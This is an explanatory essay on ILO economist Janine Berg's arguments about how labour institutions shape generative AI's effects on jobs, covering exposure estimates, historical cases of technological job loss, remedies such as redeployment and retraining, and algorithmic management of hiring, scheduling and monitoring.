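# Janine Berg on managing generative AI in the workplace

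## Who Janine Berg is and why she says policy decides what AI does to work

Janine Berg is a labour economist at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. Since 2023 she has written and spoken about how generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, code, images or other content on request) affects jobs. She thinks the technology alone determines little about whether workers end up better or worse off, and that labour law, unions, unemployment insurance and how firms introduce the software matter more.

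Berg came to AI from labour law. She earned a doctorate in economics at the New School for Social Research in New York and joined the ILO in 2002. According to Fairwork, an Oxford research project on platform work, she was an employment specialist in the ILO's Brazil office from 2008 to 2011. She published a book on labour institutions and inequality in 2015 and spoke on the same theme at a UN trade meeting in February 2019, in *Protecting Workers for the Benefit of Economies and Societies* (2019). She held her views on institutions before she applied them to AI, which is a reason to ask how much of her argument rests on evidence about AI and how much on older evidence about labour markets.

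By November 2025, Berg was Senior Economist and Head of the Effective Labour Institutions Unit in the ILO's Research Department, according to the author note in *AI in human resource management* (Berg and Johnston, 2025), a working paper she wrote with Hannah Johnston of York University in Toronto. People Matters mistakenly calls her the ILO's chief economist in *AI in HR needs human judgement, not just blind automation*.

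Berg's publications do not set ILO policy, and the ILO's working papers carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' own. Governments, employers' organisations and workers' organisations govern the ILO jointly, and their delegates adopt its formal standards at a yearly conference. One of these standards, a 1982 recommendation on dismissals that Berg cites, encourages employers to look for alternatives to job cuts and to consult workers' organisations. But Gilbert Houngbo, the ILO's Director-General, takes a similar view to Berg's. He wrote in *A moment of choice* (2026), his report to that year's conference: "Technology alone does not determine outcomes. Policies and institutions do." He also cites Berg and Johnston on personnel software. His report carries the same notice as the working papers, and neither employers nor unions have to agree with it.

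### Her statements since 2023

Berg and Paweł Gmyrek, a researcher at the ILO, wrote the brief *Automation Hits the Knowledge Worker* for a UN science and technology forum in May 2023. It is dated 21 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Berg and Gmyrek (2023) argued that public attention was on lost jobs, while the larger effect would be on the daily tasks of people who kept theirs. They also argued that technology is neither inherently good nor bad, and that its impact depends on how people manage it.

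In August 2023 they and their colleague David Bescond published the ILO's first worldwide estimates of the jobs that generative AI could affect. In 2024 Berg explained the estimates in an interview on 10 January, a webinar on 9 April that Power At Work (2024) republished, a talk on 30 May at the WSIS Forum (a UN meeting on the information society) and slides dated 20–21 November. Her blog post on technological unemployment and her interview with UNRIC, a UN information office, are undated, but in both she treats ILO research from 2024 as recent. Revised estimates followed in May 2025. Berg spoke to a workshop in Bogotá on 11 September 2025, and her paper with Johnston came out that November. On 1 June 2026 she sat on the panel *AI and decent work* (ILO 2026) at the ILO conference.

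Her emphasis shifted over those three years. At first she focused mainly on the number of jobs at risk, although she addressed job quality from the first brief. By November 2024 she was asking for "workers in the loop", her phrase for involving workers in the design, introduction and revision of workplace technology. She also wanted red lines, which are uses that the law should prohibit because they infringe fundamental rights. In *Generative AI and jobs*, prepared for the Bogotá workshop, Berg (2025) said that AI can take over managers' functions as well as workers' tasks. Her paper with Johnston is much harsher and deals only with algorithmic management, the use of software to do managers' work such as hiring, scheduling or rating people. Berg and Johnston attribute these tools' faults to crude objectives, poor data and opaque programming.

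That is slightly at odds with the line that technology is neither good nor bad. If a hiring tool fails because nobody can measure the quality it is meant to measure, good institutions can keep it out of the workplace, but they cannot make it work. Even so, her main claim in the Bogotá slides is still, as in the 2023 brief, that AI transforms more jobs than it removes and that management of the process decides whether the change is good.

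### The realist position

Berg states her general view most fully in the blog post *Minimizing the negative effects of AI-induced technological unemployment*. She describes pessimists, who fear a future without work, and optimists, who expect machines to relieve people of mind-numbing tasks and make everyone richer. She calls herself a realist. Realists think the outcome isn't fixed, because societies can choose whether and how to deploy a technology, who gets the gains, and what happens to the people who lose out.

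A realist can expect the same software to do little harm in one country and a great deal in another, so this position is not an average of the two forecasts. Berg also believes that most jobs will survive, because there are limits to what AI can do and greater limits to what it can do well. She expects some jobs to go, and thinks the people who lose them may suffer for years, as hand spinners and telephone operators once did. Her belief about AI's limits may become outdated, because AI systems have improved a great deal since she wrote the post and may well go on improving. Her claim about choice could still hold if that belief turned out to be wrong.

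Berg's first choice is to avoid job losses. One way is to steer innovation towards tools that complement workers, as the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson advocate in their book *Power and Progress*. Another, which she thinks more feasible in the short run, is to move threatened staff to other jobs in the same organisation. Where jobs are still lost, she wants social protection, meaning public income support and insurance such as unemployment benefit, and retraining, for instance for care work or green industries.

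In *The ways AI will change the future of work*, Berg (2024) warned that without such measures "more jobs than necessary" would go. This implies that some losses are necessary and that policy can prevent only the rest. Even then, a society may be unable to act on its choice because its government moves too slowly or because each firm fears that a competitor will automate first. "Societies can decide" would then be true only in the sense that drivers in a traffic jam could all decide to take the bus. In the same interview, Berg included the balance of power and the voice of affected workers in her list of things for governments to consider, so she identified the problem but did not solve it.

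### Six aspects of a job

If most jobs change and few vanish, much depends on job quality, which includes pay, hours, security, use of skills, autonomy, pace, health and social contact. At the WSIS Forum, Berg described how each of six aspects of job quality could improve or worsen. The transcript in Digital Watch's *The Impact of Digitalisation and AI on Employment Quality* (2024) is machine-generated and prints part of her talk under the moderator's name, but the argument is easy to follow.

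| Aspect | How technology could improve it | How technology could worsen it |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | Demand for some skills rises, and pay with it; firms share productivity gains | Work becomes routine, so experience earns less; employers keep the gains |
| Working time | People work from home and gain flexibility | Employers expect staff to be always available |
| Security | Businesses keep running through a shock such as the pandemic | Firms split jobs into tasks and offer them as gig work |
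| Skills | Software takes the routine work and leaves the creative work; training is easier to reach | People's skills become obsolete and they lose their jobs |
| Health and safety | Machines take on dirty and dangerous work; monitoring picks up unhealthy conditions | Faulty machinery causes graver injuries; work intensifies, with more to do in the same hours |
| Social contact | Some of the drudgery disappears | People deal with a system and no longer with colleagues or a manager |

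Several of these examples have little to do with generative AI. Working from home and keeping businesses running during the pandemic depended more on laptops and video calls, so the list is more useful for raising questions about any workplace technology than as evidence about generative AI.

Berg thinks the institutions around the job decide between the two columns. She names minimum wages and collective bargaining, which can settle how a company shares its profits. She emphasizes social dialogue most, the ILO's term for negotiation, consultation or exchange of information among employers, workers' representatives and governments. This can happen through unions, but she also counts less formal arrangements in which staff help design a system and say how well it works.

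### The call-centre assistant

On earnings, Berg cited a study in which an AI assistant made entry-level call-centre staff much more efficient. Her description fits research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on 5,179 customer-support agents. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, reports that the assistant raised productivity, improved customers' mood and reduced staff turnover. New and less-skilled agents gained most, while the most skilled and experienced got no significant help. The researchers also analysed the text of the conversations and found that less-skilled agents had begun to communicate more like skilled ones, which suggests that the assistant spread the best agents' habits to the rest of the staff.

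Suppose a new agent solves two problems an hour and a veteran solves three, and the veteran earns 50% more. The AI assistant raises the newcomer's rate to two and a half and leaves the veteran's at three, so the veteran's advantage falls from 50% to 20%. The employer could raise the newcomer's pay, since the newcomer now produces 25% more. It could leave wages alone and keep the difference. Or it could decide that a 50% premium is too much for a 20% advantage, freeze the veterans' pay and hire beginners as they leave. This last possibility is roughly what Berg worries about. The veterans would have some reason to feel cheated, since the assistant was passing on their way of handling calls.

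The software is the same in all of these cases, but the institutions on Berg's list are not interchangeable, even in her own example. A collective agreement with a seniority scale would rule out the pay freeze, and one with a productivity bonus would require the employer to share the gain. A minimum wage may hold up a newcomer's pay, but it does nothing for a veteran who earns well above it.

The reported results cover output, customers and turnover, but not what employers do about pay. Other call centres may not see the same gains. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, AI improved interactions with customers but not the resolution of their problems. It also disrupted the workflow of the top performers, which is a more direct loss than losing a pay premium.

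### How the ILO counts exposed jobs

Berg's view that most jobs will change and few will disappear draws on the ILO's estimates of exposure, the degree to which generative AI could technically do the tasks of a job. In 2023 Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond started with the ILO's international classification, which lists 436 occupations and the tasks in each. They asked GPT-4 to score every task from 0 (AI cannot do it) to 1 (AI can do all of it), then looked at how the scores were distributed within each occupation. An occupation had automation potential if AI could do most of its tasks, as with data-entry operators. It had augmentation potential if AI could do some tasks while the worker kept the rest, and Berg gave her own research job as an example. They used labour force surveys from more than 140 countries to estimate how many people worked in these occupations.

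In 2023, an estimated 2.3% of the world's jobs, or 75 million, were open to automation, and about 13%, or 427 million, were open to augmentation, roughly six times as many. A less often repeated figure from the same work appears in Berg's November 2024 slides, *Generative AI and jobs* (Berg, 2024), which place an additional 16% of employment at the junction of automation and augmentation. That is more than the other two groups combined, and whether those jobs are automated or augmented will affect the total far more than the 2.3% will.

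*Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) combined human ratings with a model's judgement, where earlier work had relied on a model alone. The team surveyed 1,640 people working in Poland about tasks in their own occupational group and collected 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks, which experts reviewed over several rounds. An AI model then used the human scores to rate the rest of the nearly 30,000 tasks in the Polish classification and those in the international one. The study also replaced the earlier categories with four gradients of exposure. One worker in four is in an occupation with some exposure, and 3.3% are in the highest gradient, where AI could do most of the tasks and the tasks differ little from one another. Total exposure runs from 11% of employment in low-income countries to 34% in high-income ones. In high-income countries, 9.6% of women's jobs are in the highest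 gradient, compared with 3.5% of men's, largely because women hold so many of the clerical posts.

The 3.3% and the earlier 2.3% aren't directly comparable, because the method and the categories changed. Berg had told UNRIC that "at most" 2.3% of jobs could be fully automated, but no such ceiling holds for long, because the scores describe the technology of a certain date. Gmyrek and colleagues raised the scores for some highly digitised occupations. They worked with models of the GPT-4o generation, which are far behind those of late 2026, so the one-in-four figure is probably too low by now.

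Berg devotes a slide to the warning "Exposure ≠ Impact". A firm may lack the money, skills or internet connection to do what is technically possible, and estimates of exposure leave out jobs that do not exist yet. In Latin America, workers in nearly half of the occupations that could gain from augmentation do not use a computer at work, while workers in those at risk of automation mostly do. The ILO and the World Bank have since studied 135 countries and likewise expect that disruption may reach developing economies before productivity gains do.

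On another slide, however, she predicts that the real impact will be "much less" than the exposed share. Exposure scores support that forecast no better than they support a forecast of mass unemployment. She and her co-authors were more careful in January 2024, when they asked readers to treat their study as a call for measures and not as reassurance.

### What would count against her

Berg sometimes comes close to arguing that policy was good if workers do well and bad if they do badly, which would fit any outcome. She comes closest in the WSIS talk, where she says every aspect of a job can get better or worse.

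It is hard to deny that policy makes some difference, but Berg makes the stronger claim that it matters more than the technology. Researchers could test this by comparing pay, job losses and the pace of work across occupations with different exposure to AI and across countries with different institutions. If an occupation's exposure predicted nearly all the differences and the country almost none, Berg would be wrong. A smaller test, based on the call-centre case, would introduce the same assistant in a country where unions bargain for the whole industry and in one where they do not. If the veterans' premium shrank equally fast in both, bargaining would not have protected it.

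Berg has also made narrower claims that researchers can check. In the blog post, she says that losing a job lowers people's later earnings and raises their risk of further unemployment everywhere, but less so in countries with robust labour institutions and social protection. The studies behind this claim are about unemployment in general, not AI. She also told UNRIC that workers are more open to new technology in the European countries with the strongest workplace consultation, the Nordic ones and then Germany. This is weaker support for her view, because openness is an attitude and does not show that workers fared better. The Nordic countries are also rich and have generous welfare states, either of which might make people more open to new technology.

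*AI inhibits job prospects of young people, says Geneva-based ILO* (Swissinfo, 2026) reports the ILO's finding that AI makes it harder to get a first job, which offers a current test of Berg's view. If job prospects for beginners in equally exposed occupations turn out to worsen as much in Denmark as in the United States, institutions have less effect than Berg thinks.

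## Job loss: hand spinners, telephone operators and today's office clerks

Berg illustrates her warning about job loss with hand spinners in eighteenth-century Britain and telephone operators in the United States between the world wars, two groups of women whose work was taken over by machines.

### The hand spinners

In the 1770s hand spinning employed more than 8% of Britain's population, mostly women and children working at home. Berg writes that this work began to disappear in the 1780s and that rural incomes suffered for half a century because the women found nothing to replace it. The new factories were in towns. By 1850 they employed less than 1% of the population, and fewer than half of their workers were women and girls.

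Berg relies here on the historian Ben Schneider, who conservatively estimates the number of spinners at about 700,000 in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*. By 1851, 1% of Britain's roughly 21 million people was only 210,000, so more than two-thirds of the jobs had gone. The percentages exaggerate the fall a little because the population had more than doubled by then.

Nobody counted the unemployed in those years, so Schneider worked from more than 200 written sources. The best is an 1834 inquiry into poor relief. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none. Schneider also compared places that appear in both this inquiry and the agricultural writer Arthur Young's surveys of about 1770. Only one had little or irregular work for women in 1770, but half did by the 1830s. Other changes in the countryside over those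 sixty years may explain part of the decline, but a number of parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

Schneider calls the case atypical. Few technologies have threatened an occupation that large, and output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. The case shows that technological unemployment can last for decades, but not that it usually does.

### The telephone operators

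Until the 1920s most American callers needed an operator to connect them by plugging wires into a switchboard. Mechanical exchanges let callers dial for themselves. Berg writes that the telephone industry employed over 300,000 people in the 1920s and that mechanisation cut employment by 80%.

This claim is too strong, because the 300,000 covers the whole industry, including people who never worked a switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50% to 80% in a city once it converted to dialling. Nationally, the telephone industry had about 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. The total stayed above its 1920 level because the network kept growing and many cities had not yet converted. Berg's argument still holds, since it depends on what happened to women in the cities that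 did convert.

Feigenbaum and Gross followed these women from one census to the next. Most women changed their surname on marriage, so they used family trees that genealogists had put online. They compared operators in converted cities with operators elsewhere, and with other working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about seven percentage points less likely to have any job if their city had converted. Operators who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

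Young women who reached working age after the conversion did much better. Nearly 2% of the jobs held by women their age had vanished, but their employment rate did not fall. Offices hired more typists and secretaries, often in industries that had never employed any, and restaurants hired more staff. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in wages, although their data could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction. But employment fell after a conversion in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, so the newcomers needed the economy to be creating other jobs.

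Neither case shows how much Berg's remedies would have helped, because the spinners had no unemployment insurance and the United States had no national system until the late 1930s. What happened to these women is instead evidence of how bad things can get without the institutions Berg wants.

### Scarring

Economists use "scarring" for the lasting damage that unemployment does to a person's later work and pay. Suppose a clerk who earns $2,000 a month loses her job, spends six months looking for another and then takes one at $1,700. She loses $12,000 in pay while unemployed and another $3,600 a year in the new job. After three years and four months in that job, the lower pay has cost her as much as the unemployment did, and the loss continues. Her pay may be lower because she lost her seniority or because her skills were useful mainly to her old employer.

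Berg writes that scarring occurs in booms as well as slumps, and among all types of worker. One of the best-known studies, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, found that long-serving American workers who left distressed firms lost about 25% of their yearly earnings over the long term.

According to Berg, unemployment benefit reduces scarring as well as replacing income, because it gives people time to find a good job. Her case for benefits as replacement income is strong, but her case that they reduce scarring is weaker because the evidence is divided. Arash Nekoei and Andrea Weber found in 2017 that people in Austria who could draw benefits for longer went on to slightly better-paid jobs. In Germany, Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender found in 2016 that longer benefits led to slightly lower pay. Both results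 are plausible, because a longer benefit lets people turn down a bad offer, but each extra month out of work can make the next offer worse. These studies compare longer benefits with shorter ones, so they provide little evidence about having no benefit at all, which is the situation of many workers in poorer countries.

### The clerks

Berg thinks clerical workers, such as secretaries, receptionists and customer-service staff, are most at risk today. Their numbers had been falling for 10 to 15 years before AI had much effect. In her interview with UNRIC, she said that 24% of clerical tasks were highly exposed to automation by generative AI and another 58% were moderately exposed. In other occupational groups, the highly exposed share was between 1% and 4%. Women hold many of these clerical jobs, so the ILO's 2023 estimates put 3.7% of women's employment at risk of automation, compared with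 1.4% of men's.

When young women could no longer become telephone operators, many went into typing and secretarial work. If AI now reduces clerical work, the next generation will need another kind of job to expand.

The gap in computer use that Gmyrek and Hernan Winkler of the World Bank found in Latin America delays the benefits of AI more than the job losses, because most of the workers at risk already have computers. Poor digital infrastructure therefore gives clerks there less protection than one might expect. Using a computer doesn't mean that an employer will automate the job, but it does remove one obstacle.

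The Latin American jobs at risk are also good ones. Berg describes the people in them as relatively well-educated urban women with formal contracts, often in banking, insurance or the public sector. A woman who loses such a job may have to turn to informal self-employment, and would then usually lose her social insurance as well as her salary.

### Who has lost out so far

Large-scale job losses had not appeared by 2026. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, a review for the ILO by Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026), describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries. More than 80% of the firms that used AI reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%. In Denmark, researchers using records for the whole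 labour market found practically no effect on earnings, hours or jobs through 2024.

Young people have fared worse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest, a relative fall of about 19%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

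Economists disagree about whether AI caused the decline. Merola and colleagues, writing about an earlier version of the study, noted that the decline began before ChatGPT and coincided with rising interest rates. The OECD (2026) also says the available evidence does not show AI harming young people's prospects, and that the trend is older than large language models. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They concede that the gap shrinks when they control for education and that national surveys show a smaller gap, and they do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. But the decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which interest rates alone would not explain, so AI is probably part of the cause.

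The pattern is similar in France. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that, since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to generative AI than in others, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*).

The ILO found only small changes worldwide in its August 2026 report on youth employment. *ILO: Global youth unemployment rises amid AI disruption* (Kanth, 2026) gives a youth unemployment rate of 12.4% in 2025, up from 12.3% in 2023, while the adult rate fell from 3.7% to 3.6%. The ILO estimates that 6.1% of the jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 are in the categories most exposed to AI. Altiorem's summary of the report, *Global employment trends for youth 2026*, puts the share at 14.3% in high-income countries and 0.9% in low-income ones. The ILO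 calculated that 5.6 million young people would be affected if a tenth of the exposed jobs disappeared, but the tenth is an assumption, not a forecast. Sukti Dasgupta, an ILO director, told People Matters that AI's direct impact on jobs was still unclear.

These findings look like the reverse of the switchboard case, in which established operators suffered and newcomers found other work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that generative AI is good at written knowledge, most of what a beginner brings to a job, and worse at what people learn through experience. The dial exchange, by contrast, replaced the whole task of connecting a local call, however experienced the operator was.

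The contrast depends partly on what the researchers counted, though. Feigenbaum and Gross also found a huge fall in young women's jobs within the affected occupation. They could call the outcome mild only because they checked whether the women had jobs of any kind. The American payroll data are less reassuring on that measure. By June 2026, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample was 2% below its November 2022 level, while employment in every older group had grown. But the sample leaves out firms that opened after it began, and some of the missing young workers may work at those firms.

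### Avoiding dismissals

Berg would most like companies to build technology that complements workers. Developers and the employers who buy from them would have to act, and governments could influence them through research funding, taxes or their own purchasing. Berg does not say who should pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues provide some support for the idea. They found that employment was flat or rising in occupations where people used AI mainly as a complement. But this comparison between occupations does not show that a government can get employers to use AI as a complement in other occupations. An employer can use the same chatbot to help a clerk draft replies or to send replies without her.

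More immediately, she proposes moving threatened staff to other posts and adjusting working hours. Two ILO standards from 1982 cover this. Convention 158 binds the countries that have ratified it, which include France but not the United States. It requires employers to have a valid reason for dismissal, which may be the needs of the business, and to consult workers' representatives when they plan dismissals for economic or technological reasons. Recommendation 166, which is not binding, lists alternatives to dismissal, including internal transfers, retraining, shorter hours and restrictions on hiring. The employer bears most of the cost, although some governments subsidise shorter hours.

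AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, was well placed to do this. A conversion took two or three years to prepare, and as many as 40% of operators left each year. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring would have only 36 of every 100 operators left after two years, without dismissing anyone. Yet not enough operators were redeployed. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found only 18 back with the telephone company a year later. Another 33 had jobs elsewhere, and many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

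Berg does not discuss how redeploying staff can reduce openings for beginners. Suppose an office has 100 clerks, of whom ten leave each year and are replaced by ten beginners. AI allows the office to manage with 80. The employer consults the union, promises that nobody will lose their job and stops hiring for two years. The employer has followed Recommendation 166 closely, but 20 young people have not got a first job, and they were not included in the consultation because they had no employer.

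So a remedy designed for the operators over 25 could worsen the problem that now seems most pressing. It isn't a bad remedy, since dismissing 20 clerks would do them lasting harm and still leave no vacancies. But a redeployment agreement would be fairer if it reserved some places for apprentices. Employers may need encouragement to offer these places, because each firm would like to recruit experienced staff without paying for the years they spend learning. If every firm recruits this way, there will eventually be too few experienced people to hire.

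### Support after job loss

Employers and workers usually fund unemployment insurance through contributions, sometimes supplemented by taxes. It would have helped the displaced operators through their months without pay. It does much less for informal workers and for first-time jobseekers, who often have no record of contributions. Both groups would need benefits funded from general taxation.

Berg treats retraining as a collective responsibility and wants employers and unions to help design the courses, so that the skills match real vacancies. Governments would normally pay, or employers would through a levy. Evaluations give cautious support for retraining. In 2018 David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined more than 200 studies of employment programmes and found average effects that were close to zero in the short run but more positive after two or three years, especially for women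 and in programmes that built skills. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed randomised trials of American courses that train low-wage workers for particular industries, and found large and lasting gains in earnings. But these courses screened applicants and gave them much extra support, so a country could not expect the same gains from sending every redundant clerk on a course. Trainees also need an income until the gains arrive, so retraining depends on social protection.

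Finally, Berg wants public and private investment in care work and green industries. This is one of the few items on her list that would help newcomers as much as established workers, because it creates vacancies. The switchboard study supports this, since young women found other work where demand was strong but not where it had collapsed. However, some of the replacement jobs were in restaurants and paid less. Similarly, a bank clerk who moves into care work may have a secure job but a much smaller salary unless whoever funds the care, often the government, pays more for it. Berg's post cites no evaluation of such a programme.

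### Does job protection keep people from better work?

Many economists would object that protecting existing jobs keeps people in declining firms when they could move to growing ones. It may also make employers reluctant to hire, because dismissing someone later will be difficult. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found some evidence for the first point in *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (2023), a study of an Italian scheme that pays workers when their firm cuts their hours. The scheme saved jobs, but when a firm's troubles were lasting, it also slowed the movement of workers to more productive firms. AI is more like a lasting change than a temporary slump, so subsidising shorter hours would probably delay many job losses rather than prevent them.

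Berg's best reply is that people who lose their jobs often do not move to better work. The displaced telephone operators tended to end up in worse-paid occupations or without work. A transfer within the firm moves someone out of a shrinking role without making them unemployed, and Convention 158 still allows an employer to dismiss staff it no longer needs. Strict dismissal law also cannot be the main reason for the weak hiring of young people, because the same pattern appears in the United States, where most employers can dismiss staff easily.

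Denmark suggests a compromise in which employers can dismiss people fairly easily, while the state provides generous benefits and a lot of retraining. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the reduced demand for novices in the United States with negligible effects in Denmark. Berg could cite this as evidence that institutions matter, but it would favour her proposals for income support over those for alternatives to dismissal. The Danish records also stop in 2024, and the American gap has widened since, so the contrast may not last.

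### How long will AI's limits last?

All of this depends on Berg's assumption that AI's limits will preserve most jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that people can do entirely on a computer, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

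The model still fell short on most projects, and a freelance project is easier to hand over than a whole job. A receptionist, for example, also calms angry visitors and knows whom to call when the lift breaks. Merola and colleagues cite research suggesting that jobs survive when their tasks are hard to separate. Firms can also be slow to automate. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, note that mechanical switching existed in the 1880s, but AT&T took nearly a century to automate its exchanges.

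But after a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, it would be unwise to assume that AI will keep doing office work badly. Berg's examples of jobs that cannot be automated, such as emergency medical technicians and food preparers, involve physical work, so they offer clerks no reassurance. Offices can also start using a new AI model much faster than AT&T could automate its telephone exchanges, because AT&T had to install equipment in each one.

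If AI's limits in office work disappear, some of Berg's remedies will work less well than others. Redeployment requires other posts in the same organisation, and a bank that no longer needs its clerks may not need many more analysts either. Retraining for office work would have the same problem. Governments would have to rely much more on income support and investment in jobs such as care, the parts of her plan that cost them the most.

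## Surveillance and pressure at work: software that hires, schedules and rates people

Berg expects most people to keep their jobs, so she also asks whether people or software will manage them. In her November 2024 slides, on the IMF's website, she follows her estimates of exposed jobs with four management tasks that software can take over: assigning work, monitoring it, coaching workers and evaluating them.

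Much of this software is older than generative AI, and some of it isn't AI at all. Warehouse scanners, for example, don't need a language model. Berg and Johnston trace scheduling algorithms back to a 1950s method for planning large projects. They trace the enthusiasm for measuring staff to the 1980s, when personnel managers began looking for numerical links between how a firm treated its workers and how well it did.

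It still makes sense to discuss algorithmic management and generative AI together, because the companies that sell personnel software are adding AI to it, and AI can analyse conversations, which older software could not. But most of Berg's evidence on algorithmic management is about older kinds of system, such as scanners, so it is not evidence about tools like ChatGPT.

### A test with three parts

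Berg and Johnston assess a system by its objective, its data and its programming. An objective like "find the best candidate" is harder to define than "find the shortest route", because people disagree about what makes a good employee and much of it is difficult to measure.

The data must be accurate and suitable for the objective. Some employers ask applicants to inflate a digital balloon for a reward, and use the results to judge their appetite for risk and their reaction time. Collecting results from a more diverse group would make the data more representative, but would not show that the game predicts job performance.

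Programming covers the rules that turn data into a decision, whether people wrote them or the system learned them. In one experiment that Berg and Johnston describe, Facebook showed a gender-neutral advertisement for science and technology careers to fewer women than men. The researchers thought this happened because the system minimised costs and advertisements aimed at women cost more. An employer who buys such a system may be unable to discover this kind of problem, because the seller keeps the code secret.

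Berg and Johnston think the objective of hiring software is a bigger problem than biased data, which critics usually focus on. Their main example supports this view.

### Scoring a "growth mindset"

In 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada, which manages the federal civil service, piloted a hiring system from a Toronto start-up, hoping to make hiring faster and fairer and to match people better to jobs. Berg and Johnston worked out how the system functions from the company's patent filing.

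The client wanted candidates with a "growth mindset", a psychologists' term for the belief that people can develop their abilities. Candidates answered recorded questions that the designers had written to draw out particular words. Software transcribed the answers and searched them for words on a list, such as "growth", "development" and "learning". Candidates who used these words more often scored higher, and the system could score a sentence, an answer or the whole interview. It then ranked the candidates, and the results informed the hiring decision.

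Two applicants might be asked to describe a mistake they made. One replies that every setback is a learning opportunity and that growth and development matter to him. The other says that she lost a client's files, spent two days finding out why the backup had failed and rewrote the instructions to prevent a repeat. He has used three words from the list and she has used none, although her answer is much better evidence of a growth mindset.

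The objective is weak because a growth mindset may not make someone a good civil servant, and using certain words is poor evidence of that mindset. The data are accurate if the transcription is, but they measure vocabulary rather than mindset. The programming is the smallest problem because a word count is easy to understand. Greater transparency would not have fixed these problems and might have made the system worse, because applicants would have learned which words to use.

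The patent describes how the product can work, but the pilot may have used a different version. Berg and Johnston do not report how well the top-ranked candidates did in their jobs. They also admit that the right phrases can fool human interviewers, so the case shows that the software kept an old weakness, not that it made hiring worse. A current language model would probably understand the second applicant's answer. The employer would still have to decide whether a growth mindset was worth looking for, a difficulty that also held up a multinational's hiring tool.

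### Speed targets, call scripts and screen time

Warehouse software passes the test fairly easily. The objective is to collect more items an hour, the worker's scanner records each item, and the calculation is simple. Berg and Johnston accept that such measurements are relatively accurate, but object that the targets are high and keep rising.

Suppose five warehouse workers collect 90 items an hour, five collect 110, and the warehouse sets its target at the average, 100. If the slower five speed up to 100, the average rises to 105 and they are below target again. The problem lies in the choice of target, and an employer could prevent it by fixing the target at a safe pace. Better measurement makes the problem worse, because the system records every slow hour and can issue a warning automatically.

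Monitoring office staff has the opposite fault. After the pandemic sent people home, many employers began to track keystrokes, mouse movements, screen activity and emails. These tools record activity accurately but are a poor guide to performance. An employee reading a printed contract appears to be away. Two colleagues who exchange dozens of messages may be working well together or arguing. If managers reward screen time, employees will spend more time on screen, even if their work doesn't improve.

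Call centres have both problems. Software counts calls and times them accurately. It also analyses the agent's voice and words, guesses at mood, and recommends what to say and how to sound. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied also suggested replies, and it helped beginners. The effect of such advice on agents depends largely on whether they can ignore it and whether the employer scores them on following it.

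Berg's slides quote a technician's complaint from a 2023 study by Virginia Doellgast and colleagues. The technician could fix the problem on many calls, but "they have removed my ability to modify equipment or processes". The customer presumably has to wait for somebody else. One quotation cannot show how common this is, and the company may have had a reason, such as preventing inconsistent changes to its network. But the complaint illustrates how losing the authority to use a skill can make a job worse without any change in pay or hours.

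### The same kinds of software in four countries

If institutions matter as much as Berg thinks, similar software should do less harm where workers have more protection. The best-known comparison is *Algorithmic Management practices in regular workplaces* (Rani, Pesole and González Vázquez, 2024), a joint study by the ILO and the European Commission. It covers logistics firms and hospitals in France, Italy, India and South Africa, and is based mainly on interviews with managers, workers and technical specialists.

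The harm was clearest in South African logistics. Managers raised warehouse targets without consulting anyone, cameras in trucks watched the drivers, and workers took the blame when the network failed. In an Indian warehouse, managers tracked how many items each worker picked per hour and sent slow workers for retraining. Workers at an Italian warehouse said robots had made the job less tiring, and staff at French hospitals said software for predicting patient numbers had reduced stress. Rani and colleagues conclude that regulation and institutions account for at least part of the difference.

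The study's design makes this conclusion uncertain. The researchers planned 16 case studies and completed 11, because many employers refused. Some of those who agreed probably wanted to advertise good practice. Employers approved the list of interviewees, and at the Italian warehouse supervisors sat in on interviews. People rarely complain about surveillance in front of their supervisor, so the supervisors' presence may partly explain the contrast. Rani and colleagues themselves cite other research on similar Italian warehouses, where workers reported stowing about 25% more items an hour.

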